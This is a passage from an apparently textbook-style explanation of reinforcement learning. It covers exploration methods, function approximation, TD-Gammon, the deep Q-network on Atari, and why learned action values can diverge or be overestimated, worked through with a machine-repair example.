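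Posterior sampling can miss the value of information. In an example from *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020), gold lies at an unknown place in a branching tree, and the agent can take a sensing action to learn about its location. In any sampled environment the location is already known, so the agent never senses and goes straight to the sampled location. The best plan begins by sensing, and its advantage grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

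### When the agent cannot count states

Counting visits works only if the agent returns to the same states. In a video game, the state is a picture of the screen, and the exact same picture may never appear again.

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s game for the Atari 2600 console, became the standard test of exploration. The player must visit at least 15 of its 24 trap-filled rooms to finish the first level, and reaching the first key takes about 70 well-chosen moves. The deep Q-network, an early program that estimated action values from the screen with a neural network, scored 0 on it. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) say that games like this can require hundreds of actions before the first positive reward.

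Researchers replaced counts with measures of novelty. One common method, random network distillation, trains a neural network to copy the output of a second network whose random weights are fixed. The error is high on unfamiliar screens and falls as they become familiar, so it can serve as a bonus reward.

Agent57, from DeepMind, combined novelty over the agent's whole life with novelty within the current episode. It learned 32 policies with different discount factors and different weights on novelty, and a bandit algorithm chose which one to run. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. It passed that score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reduced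 the number needed for all 57 games to 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

Novelty rewards can conflict with the task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used a small room where picking up a coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy that maximises novelty avoids the coin to visit every other square. They reduced this conflict by using separate networks to learn the values of task reward and novelty.

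Most reward bonuses also fail to encourage an agent to visit a state for the first time, because it receives the bonus only after the visit. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out this problem in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* and instead add a bonus directly to the action values, based on how badly a set of networks predicts random value functions. Their method beat two reward-bonus methods on several classic exploration tests. They think ε-greedy exploration remains common partly because the alternatives are awkward to add to existing programs.

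Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well the experience it gathers can substitute for the experience other policies would have gathered. They show that in one simple environment, policies that maximise common exploration rewards, including bonuses for low counts and for prediction errors, can gather less useful information than another available policy. They also give conditions under which existing rewards do lead to the best exploration.

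Two results from 2026 show how far exploration in these games has come.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 0 | −338 |
| Human reference | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Kapturowski and colleagues' agent (2022) | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 4,187 | −3 |
| Tree search, then training (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 |

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that learns from one continuous stream of play lasting 200 million frames, or about 39 days. It discovers skills, such as descending a ladder, that take it to hard-to-reach parts of the game, and it learns the value of using each skill as if it were a single action. A handful of skills can replace the 70 or so moves to the first key, so the agent has a shorter sequence to find. In the detective game Private Eye, one skill reaches a gun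 that otherwise takes about 600 moves in the right order to reach. Wayfarer learned to cross the hazards in Pitfall! but still failed at the game, where no agent trained on a single stream is known to have earned a positive score.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, got the highest scores in the table by exploring without reinforcement learning. They ran groups of copies of the game in parallel, taking mostly random actions. When a copy lost a life, the program replaced it with a duplicate of the most successful surviving copy, using novelty to break ties. They then used reinforcement learning to turn the best routes into a policy, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. This training used far more frames than the search.

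On the combination lock, a program that saves its place after each right action can try both actions from there, so it opens a 20-step lock in at most 40 moves. But it has to be able to restore a saved state. This takes little compute in a simulator or for a language model, which only needs to restore the earlier text.

Success on Atari does not guarantee success on other games. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents cannot clear the more complex Game Boy games with curiosity rewards alone.

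### When trials are real

Mhammedi and Cohan note that restoring arbitrary earlier states is often impractical on physical systems. For example, a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the state before the drop.

Real trials are also slow. If the workshop makes one decision a week, an agent that runs a worn machine in only one period out of sixty needs years to collect a few samples of that action. Unlike a computer game, the workshop cannot be run faster to collect them sooner.

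The main remedies can even be dangerous, because they treat untried actions as promising. Suppose the machine has a speed setting that would permanently wreck it. An optimistic agent tries the setting because it has never done so before, and loses the 30 that a good machine was worth. Jin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the problem starts afresh after every H steps, so that a mistake can affect only one episode.

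Safe exploration therefore needs information from somewhere other than the agent's own trials. Osband and colleagues say that learning without prior knowledge requires experimenting exhaustively in every possible state. An engineer's warning about the speed setting would cost the workshop nothing, and an agent using posterior sampling could build it into its initial distribution. A simulator helps if the simulated machine breaks when the real one would, and records of past decisions help with actions already tried.

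## Approximate values and unseen cases

Suppose the workshop's machine has 50 components, each good or worn. In each period the workshop can run the machine or repair one component, so it has 51 actions. Running earns more when fewer components are worn, good components wear out at random, and a repair costs 4. There are 2⁵⁰ states, about a quadrillion, so a table of action values needs about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ entries. An agent that made a billion updates a second would take nearly two years to update every entry once.

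Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, or weights. The simplest choice is a linear formula for each action:

Q(s,a) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if component i is worn and 0 if it is good, and each action has its own b and w's. That makes 51 weights per action and 2,601 in total.

### How one repair changes every state

The agent adjusts the weights after each step by the semi-gradient version of Q-learning:

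w ← w + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)] ∇Q(s,a)

The bracket is the usual TD error. The last factor, the gradient, lists how fast Q(s,a) changes as each weight increases. In a linear formula, the gradient is the list of inputs, with 1 for the constant b and for each worn component, and 0 for the rest. A table is the special case with one weight per entry, so each update changes a single number. The method is called semi-gradient because the update treats the target as fixed, although the target also depends on the weights.

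Suppose all the weights for repairing component 7 are zero. The agent repairs it when components 7, 12 and 30 are worn, pays 4, and reaches a state whose highest estimated action value is 25. The target is −4 + 0.8 × 25 = 16, and because the current estimate is zero, the TD error is also 16. With a step size of 0.1, the constant and the weights for components 7, 12 and 30 each rise by 1.6.

| Worn components | Has the agent repaired component 7 here? | New estimate for repairing component 7 |
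|---|---|---|
| 7, 12 and 30 | yes | 6.4 |
| 12 and 30 | no | 4.8 |
| 7 only | no | 3.2 |
| none | no | 1.6 |

The estimate has changed in all 2⁵⁰ states, because every estimate includes the constant. Some of these changes are wrong. Repairing component 7 while it is still good is pointless, yet the estimate for doing so when components 12 and 30 are worn is higher than the estimate for the sensible repair when only 7 is worn. One observation can't show which input was responsible for the result. Later experience separates their effects. If the agent repairs a good component 7 and gets a low target, the constant falls and the weight for component 7 does not change.

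The agent has learned nothing about repairing component 8, because each action has its own weights. A designer who expects all repairs to be alike could give them a shared weight for "the component under repair is worn", so that one repair would inform the estimates for all fifty repairs.

### What a linear formula leaves out

Suppose components 1 and 2 are a pump and its spare. The machine earns 10 if at least one of them works and 2 if both are worn. In a linear formula, a worn pump lowers the estimate by the same amount whether or not the spare works. The best linear fit to the four cases gives 12 with both good, 8 with one worn, and 4 with both worn, so every estimate is off by 2.

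An extra input that equals 1 only when both pumps are worn would fix this. But 50 components make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the designer would have to know which of them matter. A neural network learns such inputs itself. Each unit in its middle, or "hidden", layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a curved function to it, which lets the unit respond to a combination, such as two worn pumps, in a way that a plain sum can't. The semi-gradient update stays the same, except that the gradient now covers the weights in every layer.

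### TD-Gammon

Sutton and Barto's backgammon example of such learning is TD-Gammon. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. Deep search was also impractical because the dice can fall in 21 ways, with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking even one turn ahead means considering several hundred continuations.

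TD-Gammon's basic network had 198 inputs, which recorded how many checkers each side had at each place on the board, 40 hidden units, and about 8,000 weights. Its four outputs estimated each side's chances of winning an ordinary game or a double-stakes one. TD-Gammon learned the values of positions rather than actions, because it knew the rules and could work out the position that each move led to. It played both sides, and always chose the move with the best expected outcome for the side whose turn it was.

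If Yₜ is the network's estimate at position t, the weights changed after each move by

α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)(∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …).

The first factor is a TD error without rewards or discounting. The second applies the correction to earlier positions too, multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each move back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate.

At first, both sides played randomly, and games often took hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit its opponent's exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, the best network with only the raw board as input matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, and the resulting program was much stronger than any earlier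 one.

| Version | Games against leading human players | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | lost 13 points |
| 2.0 | 38 | lost 7 points |
| 2.1 | 40 | lost 1 point |

Version 2.0 also searched two moves deep, so learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The program trained on 1.5 million games, according to lecture slides titled *TD-Gammon*. It also changed how experts play. For thirty years they had played certain opening rolls by leaving a checker exposed on a useful point, but they largely stopped after TD-Gammon's analysis favored another move.

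TD-Gammon played at master level even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which would normally be too inaccurate for such play. Tesauro found that the errors largely cancelled. The positions a player chooses between on one turn are nearly alike, so the network's estimates for them were all off by about the same amount, and it still ranked them correctly. The dice also helped by taking the program to varied positions without deliberate exploration and by ensuring that games ended.

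The network first learned the linear part of the problem, for example that exposed checkers are bad, and this was enough to beat a typical beginner. Later it learned that one point on the board is valuable early in the game and a liability near the end, which no linear formula in the raw inputs can express. Tesauro expected a linear start to help much less in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

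### The deep Q-network

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind applied Q-learning with a neural network to seven Atari games, using only the screen and the score. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, so in principle a game can have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸. The program, called a deep Q-network, beat an expert human player on three games and was far behind on three others. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that the result shocked games researchers, most of whom had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

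| Game | Deep Q-network, 2013 | Expert human |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |

The better-known 2015 version played 49 games with the same design and settings. Its input was the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. A single screen would not satisfy the Markov condition, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Three layers of the network detected patterns in small patches of the image, and a layer of 512 units combined them. The output layer gave one value for each of up to 18 joystick actions, so choosing a move took only one pass through the network. The network had about 1.7 million weights.

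The agent made 50 million decisions per game and held each for four frames, which comes to about 39 days of play. It followed an ε-greedy policy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The designers clipped every reward to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same step size would suit every game, but this meant the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

Two mechanisms made training stable enough to work. The first was a replay buffer, a store of the last million steps. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, and each update changes the values of many states, so a network that learns from frames in order keeps adjusting to wherever the agent is. For each update, the deep Q-network instead learned from 32 steps drawn at random from the buffer. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that an older policy chose. The agent used each step about eight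 times on average.

The second mechanism was a target network, a copy of the weights that supplied the next-state values in the target and stayed frozen for 10,000 updates at a time. In the repair example, repairing component 7 led to the state with components 12 and 30 worn, and the update raised an estimate in that state by 4.8, although the agent had learned nothing about it. If that estimate had been the highest there, the next target for the same repair would have been almost 4 higher. With frozen weights, the target stays fixed while the estimate moves towards it.

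Mnih and colleagues tested both mechanisms by removing them. In shorter runs on Breakout, the full agent scored 317, compared with 241 without the target network, 10 without the replay buffer and 3 without either. A linear formula with both mechanisms also scored 3. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also reports that disabling replay made performance much worse.

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0 is the score from random play and 1 is the score of a professional human tester. The deep Q-network scored above 0.75 on 29 of the 49 games.

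### Atari in 2026

Since programs passed the human reference on all 57 benchmark games, researchers have mostly made the test harder or shortened the training. Many now use "sticky" actions, where the console repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. Lintunen and Machado used this rule on ten games where progress has been difficult, with 200 million frames for each. Their agent's median score was 0.69 of the human level and its mean 0.54. This beat earlier agents that learn without a model from a single stream of play, and roughly matched a leading agent that learns a model and plays several copies of the game at once.

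Results on the whole set of games look much better, but they depend on which games are included. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a median of 127.5% of the human level over 56 games after ten million steps. Leaving out seven games to match an older benchmark changes the median by 21 percentage points. Each game had only one training run.

In *AtariBench* (2026), agents that each trained on one game still beat general vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 of 16 games. Those agents used a policy-gradient method, so the result supports reinforcement learning on a single game but not action values in particular.

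### What approximation costs

Approximation lowers some computational costs and raises others, and the answer changes with the alternative. For the machine with 50 components, the comparison is:

| Method | Numbers to store for the values | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | up to 6.5 × 10³¹ operations per sweep |
| Q-learning with a table | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ | about 50 comparisons per update |
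| Q-learning with linear formulas | 2,601 | about 2,600 multiplications per update |

At four bytes per number, the table takes 230 million gigabytes, while the weights take ten kilobytes. Other data can take more memory than the weights, though. In the deep Q-network, a million stored screens take about 7 gigabytes, while the weights take about 7 megabytes.

A single update takes more computation with a formula than with a table. The agent has to calculate the 51 next-state values instead of looking them up, which takes about fifty times as much arithmetic here. The gap is far larger for a neural network. One update of the deep Q-network took roughly 1.2 billion multiplications, while a table would have needed only a few look-ups. Updates take little computation only in comparison with planning. Rawat explains that a planning sweep updates every state, while a learner updates only the state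 it is in.

The total number of multiplications depends on how many updates the agent needs. The deep Q-network made about 12.5 million updates per game, which took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. That is less than a thousandth of the number in one planning sweep for the workshop with thirty machines, although an Atari game can have far more states. For the original two-state machine, planning takes 35 rounds of simple arithmetic, so a neural network is unnecessary.

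This total also leaves out how hard it can be to collect experience. An emulator can produce Atari frames with little effort, but a workshop that makes one decision a week would need nearly a million years to make 50 million decisions. Tesauro made the same point about financial markets, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

Training can reduce the computation needed to choose each action. Chess programs of the 1990s searched huge numbers of positions before each move. TD-Gammon did its heavy computation during training and then needed only a shallow search. Checking one of its decisions by playing the position out thousands of times took several hours of computer time.

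### Similar states, new levels and changed rules

As the repair example shows, a learned value function always produces an estimate for state-action pairs that the agent has never tried. How well it generalises to these pairs depends on how they differ from the ones the agent has tried.

The easiest new cases are states that resemble familiar ones in the same game. TD-Gammon played at master level after 1.5 million training games, in which it met perhaps 80 million positions, fewer than one in a trillion of those that exist. Atari agents also cope with new states when tested with sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the one the agent chose. The games involve no chance, so without sticky actions an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves. With them, a sequence of 70 moves, each different from the last, would go through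 unaltered about once in 560 million attempts, so an agent that does well has to cope with states that differ slightly every time.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically, and found that agents trained on 16,000 levels still did worse on new ones. In some games of their later benchmark, Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. These agents also learned by policy gradients, so the gap is not limited to Q-learning.

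Some evidence suggests that skills can transfer after much narrower training. Lintunen and Machado stopped their agent after 0.4% of its training on Montezuma's Revenge, when it had seen only the first room. One of its skills was moving right and down ladders, and another was moving left along ropes. Both worked in rooms the agent had never entered and avoided deadly skulls there. The researchers selected these two skills as illustrations, so these examples don't show how many of the others would transfer.

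Most agents play much worse when a game's rules change, even when the change makes the game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, modified Atari games by altering their memory while they ran. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

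The Pong change matters because the computer opponent normally follows the ball, so its paddle shows where the ball is. A similar correlation can mislead the learner in the repair problem. Suppose component 12 lowers the value of running by 3 when it wears out, component 30 has no effect, and the two always wear out together in the training data. If both weights start at zero, every update changes them equally, and each ends at −1.5. The estimates are correct as long as the components wear out together. When component 30 wears out alone, the estimate is too low by 1.5, and no case in the training data could have revealed the mistake.

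In tests on fifteen games, each with one change, the strongest agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on ten. The others, including the deep Q-network, did worse. Human players, who had practised the original for under half an hour, did clearly better on thirteen of the altered games, slightly worse on one and notably worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Blüml and colleagues chose the fifteen changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so ten out of fifteen is not a typical failure rate. People could also learn as they played the new version, while the agents' weights were fixed. But the agents also did worse on a wider set of changes to 17 games, although IMPALA's average there stayed above the expert human level. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled new colors better, but most changes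 to the rules still lowered their performance.

### When the right formula is not enough

These failures might come from having the wrong formula, so theorists also study the case where some setting of the weights gives Q* exactly, a condition they call realisability. Realisability is not enough for efficient learning of action values, although a similar condition is enough in supervised learning, because there the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

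An example is a 50-step process where the value of a state at step h is a weight wₕ times a single input x. The log contains only states with x = 1. Before step 50, each of these gives no reward and leads to a state at the next step with x = 1.5, where the process gives a reward and ends, but the log omits that reward. So wₕ must equal 1.5wₕ₊₁, and the log gives direct evidence only about the last weight, through the rewards recorded at step 50. If the first state has value 1, the average reward at step 50 is 1/1.5⁴⁹, or about two billionths. If single rewards vary by about 1, distinguishing this average from zero takes on the order of 10¹⁷ records. Each extra step multiplies the number of records needed by 2.25.

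This simplifies an argument that Ruosong Wang and colleagues published in 2021 for learning from a fixed log with linear formulas. The log here lacks the states with x = 1.5, but according to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that even a log that covers all the relevant states is not enough in general.

Part of the difficulty is that value functions are hard to test. In supervised learning, a designer can hold back some data and pick the candidate with the smallest error on it. Jiang (2024) points out in *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning* that no such simple test picks the true action values out of several candidates.

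The two-state repair problem shows why. Suppose the designer has held back data with equal numbers of all four state-action pairs, and scores each candidate by its average squared TD error. The true values score 4, because running a good machine gives a target of 34 or 26 when the true value is 30, and the other three pairs have no error. A candidate that wrongly values running a good machine at 29, but is otherwise correct, scores only 3.65. Because it values good machines less, its targets are closer together, and the drop in random error outweighs the error from its wrong value.

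To correct the test, the designer can find the function that best predicts each candidate's own targets. For the wrong candidate, the targets average 29.6 for running a good machine, 18 for running a worn one and 19.2 for either repair. A function with these values has an error of 3.24, all due to chance, so the remaining 0.41 of the candidate's 3.65 error is genuine. The true values equal their own average targets, so their genuine error is 0 and the corrected test selects them.

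This works only if the formula can represent those average targets. A formula is Bellman complete if, for every function it can represent, it can also represent that function's average targets. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this condition, the learner has to replace the true target with the nearest function the formula allows at each step back from the end, and the resulting errors accumulate over the horizon.

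Under Bellman completeness, an agent that learns by trial and error has regret of at most about √(CK) over K episodes, ignoring logarithms, according to a 2022 result described in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026). C measures how hard exploration is, and it is small if one fixed mixture of states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any candidate policy is likely to reach. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, which is the goal of function approximation.

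The condition is controversial. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* both object that making a formula more flexible can destroy its completeness. A formula that can represent only the true values of the repair problem is complete. If it can also represent the candidate with 29, it is no longer complete, because it can't represent 29.6, 18 and 19.2. Practitioners, however, expect a larger network to be at least as good as a smaller one. The blog post also doubts that the condition holds even approximately in practice.

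A table always satisfies the condition, since it can represent any function. The linear formulas for the 50-component machine generally don't, because the target contains the maximum of 51 linear functions, which is usually not linear. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) checks the condition by hand for a set of four functions in a tiny artificial problem. For a real problem, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the condition can rarely be checked in advance.

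Approximate completeness can still be useful. The inherent Bellman error, I, measures how far a formula is from being complete. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, uses a 2020 result for linear formulas with d weights, where the best achievable regret over K episodes grows roughly as d√K + I√d·K, leaving out the episode length. Suppose the repair formula has 2,601 weights and an error of 0.01, and adding an input for every pair of components removes the error but raises the number of weights to 65,076. By this expression, the smaller formula has lower regret for the first 15 billion episodes. Korkmaz proves more generally that a smaller, less accurate formula can perform better when data are scarce and worse when they are plentiful.

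*An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists as an open problem whether an agent learning by trial and error needs completeness when exploration is manageable and the formula can represent the true values. The researchers who first stated the problem conjecture that those two conditions are not enough without completeness. They also proved that completeness is unnecessary if the agent can return to an earlier state and try again. In the repair problem, such an agent could run the same good machine twice and multiply the two TD errors. For the true values, each error is independently 4 or −4, so the products average zero, while for the wrong candidate they average 0.36. The agent can then measure the genuine error directly, without fitting a second function.

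## Why learned values can be wrong

Q-learning can learn the wrong values even when its formula can represent the right ones. Sometimes the estimates grow without limit, and sometimes they settle too high because the update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. An agent that learns from a fixed log can also overrate an action that does not appear in the log, and it cannot try the action to correct the estimate.

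### Estimates that raise their own targets

Suppose a machine with one worn component always becomes a machine with two, then stays that way, and every reward is 0. Both states have a value of 0. The formula multiplies the number of worn components by a single weight w, so it estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. Both estimates are exact when w is 0.

Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the agent updates only the first state. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so w rises by a tenth of the gap, to 1.08. This also raises the target to 1.94, which widens the gap. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200. With a step size of 0.01, reaching that value takes about 970 updates. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example of this kind in 1997.

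The growth depends on the formula linking the two estimates, so that raising one raises the other. It also depends on bootstrapping, since the target contains an estimate. And the data are off-policy, because the agent keeps updating the first state although the machine spends only one period there. Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. In this example, taking away any one of them stops the growth:

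- A table keeps the two estimates separate. The first climbs to 1.8 and stops, because nothing moves the second from 2. Once the agent updates the second state too, both fall towards 0.
- If the agent uses real returns, every target is 0 and each update shrinks w by a tenth.
- If the agent follows the machine, most updates are for the second state, where the target is 1.8w and the estimate is 2w. Each of these lowers w by 4%, so two of them more than undo one update of the first state.

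Even if the agent updated both states equally often, w would still grow by 3.7% with every pair of updates.

Rawat uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon worked. TD-Gammon combined a neural network with bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy, from games its own policy played. The rule that any two parts are safe together holds for linear formulas and a fixed policy, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a nonlinear formula that diverges on-policy. When the policy changes with the estimates, as in SARSA, the weights may never settle. For linear formulas, Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights can only oscillate within a bounded region.

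### Baird's counterexample

The kind of failure in the two-state example can also happen when the formula has more than one weight, as Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows. Sutton and Barto's version has seven states, eight weights, no rewards, and a γ of 0.99. The formula estimates the value of state i as 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states, and the value of the seventh as w₇ + 2w₈. These weights can represent any set of seven values. The agent learns the values of a policy that always moves to the seventh state, from data collected by a policy that visits all seven equally often.

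Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so the six outer states have estimates of 3 and the seventh has an estimate of 12. The target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each outer state has an error of 8.88, which increases the shared weight w₈, while the seventh state's error of −0.12 decreases it only slightly. Because w₈ is doubled in the seventh state's estimate, the target rises too. After one sweep with a step size of 0.01, the outer estimates are 3.89 and the seventh is 13.06. With further sweeps, the weights grow without bound.

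Baird proposed a remedy, the residual gradient method, which adjusts the weights to shrink the squared TD error and accounts for the target changing with the weights. In the two-state example the error is 0.8w, and each update now multiplies w by 0.936. Rawat notes that the method always converges, but to a different solution. That solution can be wrong. In the repair problem, the candidate that valued running a good machine at 29 had a smaller average squared TD error than the true values did.

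Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the three parts of the triad as factors in one equation. For small steps, a Q-learning update changes the list of all action values approximately to

Q + αKD(TQ − Q).

TQ is the list of targets, so it contains the bootstrapping. D gives how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. K measures generalisation, meaning how far an update for one pair moves the estimate for another. For a table, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the two-state example, updating the first state moves the second state's estimate twice as far as the first's.

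The estimates will not diverge if the steps are small enough and each pair's own updates affect its value at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as much as the spillover from all other pairs combined. With γ at 0.99, the factor is 199. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive, and practical networks that learn well fall far short of it. The condition still led them to a method that cancels the spillover within each batch of data by multiplying the errors by the inverse of K. The resulting program learned stably on simulated robots without a target network, and its scores were near or above the best of the time, but it required a lot of computation.

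### What a target network does

The deep Q-network computed its targets from a frozen copy of its weights. In the two-state example, suppose the agent refreshes the copy every 100 updates. During the first 100 updates the target stays at 1.8, so w approaches 1.8 instead of reaching 2,200. When the agent copies the weights again, the target becomes 3.24 and w resumes climbing. As van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, w still diverges, but much more slowly.

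The delay can be enough in a larger problem. Achiam and colleagues speculate that it gives other updates time to average out an error, or gives the agent time to collect the missing data.

A firmer guarantee needs both a target network and truncation, which keeps the estimates within a fixed range. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of linear Q-learning that uses both and is provably stable. Halving its error takes about four times as many samples, down to a floor that depends on how well the formula can fit the action values.

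### How often deep Q-networks diverge

The deep Q-network has all three parts of the triad, but it learned to play dozens of games. To find out how close such programs come to diverging, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames a run. They varied the type of target, the number of real rewards before the bootstrap, the size of the network and how the program sampled from its replay buffer. The sampling method changes how off-policy the data are, because "prioritised" replay picks steps with large TD errors more often.

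The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. A run counted as "soft divergence" if any estimate exceeded 100.

| Change to plain Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| ten real rewards before the bootstrap instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| larger network | 53% | 67% |
| strong prioritisation instead of uniform replay | 52% | 77% |

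No run diverged without bound. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. A small change to the two-state example produces the same pattern. With a second weight, u, and state estimates of w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), the values at first seem to diverge and then return to 0. A neural network has far more freedom to recover in this way, though the experiment doesn't prove that this is how it recovers.

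Larger networks diverged more often under plain Q-learning, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to behave more like tables and diverge less. The larger networks also played better. Runs with impossible values usually scored poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best single setting across all the games used the plain Q-learning target, the least stable of the four, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

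### Bounded but not necessarily right

In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights in Q-learning with a linear formula stay bounded if the agent chooses its actions in a suitable way. Researchers had widely believed for almost thirty years that the algorithm could diverge unless modified. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, then showed how fast the average squared size of the weights falls to within a fixed bound, without changing the Q-learning update or assuming Bellman completeness.

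The agent has to follow an ε-softmax policy. It explores at random with probability ε, as an ε-greedy agent does, but otherwise chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(κQ). A larger κ makes the agent favour actions with higher estimates more strongly. κ shrinks as the weights grow, so multiplying large weights by ten leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem requires a small ε and a large starting κ, which keep the agent close to always taking its highest-valued action. The target uses the value of that same policy, so the data are nearly on-policy.

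A bound is little evidence that the values are accurate. Q-learning's estimates stop changing, on average, when they equal the closest fit to their own targets that the formula allows. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, recall that there may be no such solution, or several. The ε-softmax policy ensures that there is at least one.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, built a problem with two states, two actions and a γ of 0.75, in which the agent tries to keep costs low. The agent estimated values with a formula that had two weights and could represent the true values exactly. Even so, Q-learning had two stable solutions, one of them wrong. In 500 runs from the same starting weights, about half ended at each solution. With the costs they list, the expected total cost from the first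 state is 2.92 under the best policy and 6.56 under the policy at the wrong solution. Baird's residual gradient method could also end at two different points in this problem.

In the same problem, an agent acting completely at random always found the right solution. Acting at random doesn't work in general, though. Mehta and Meyn also give an example with one weight where a fixed random policy leaves no solution. They proved that Q-learning with one weight converges to some value under the ε-softmax policy, but with two, the weights might cycle forever. They advise training several times and keeping the best policy. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that boundedness is usually the strongest guarantee available without strong assumptions about the problem.

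### The highest of several noisy estimates

Q-learning can overestimate action values even without function approximation or gaps in the data. Suppose a state has ten actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates then averages 1.54. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so with γ = 0.9 the target is too high by about 1.4 on average, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states.

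If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly, but estimates are too high by more in states with more actions or noisier estimates. Suppose a repair in the original two-state problem costs 10 instead of 4. The workshop should then never repair, because a worn machine is worth 10 if it keeps running and −10 + 0.8 × 23.3 = 8.7 if the workshop repairs it once. Now give the good machine ten speed settings that are all equally good, and let each estimate have an error with standard deviation 3. The highest of the ten estimates averages 27.9, so repairing seems to be worth 12.4, and the workshop pays for repairs that lose money.

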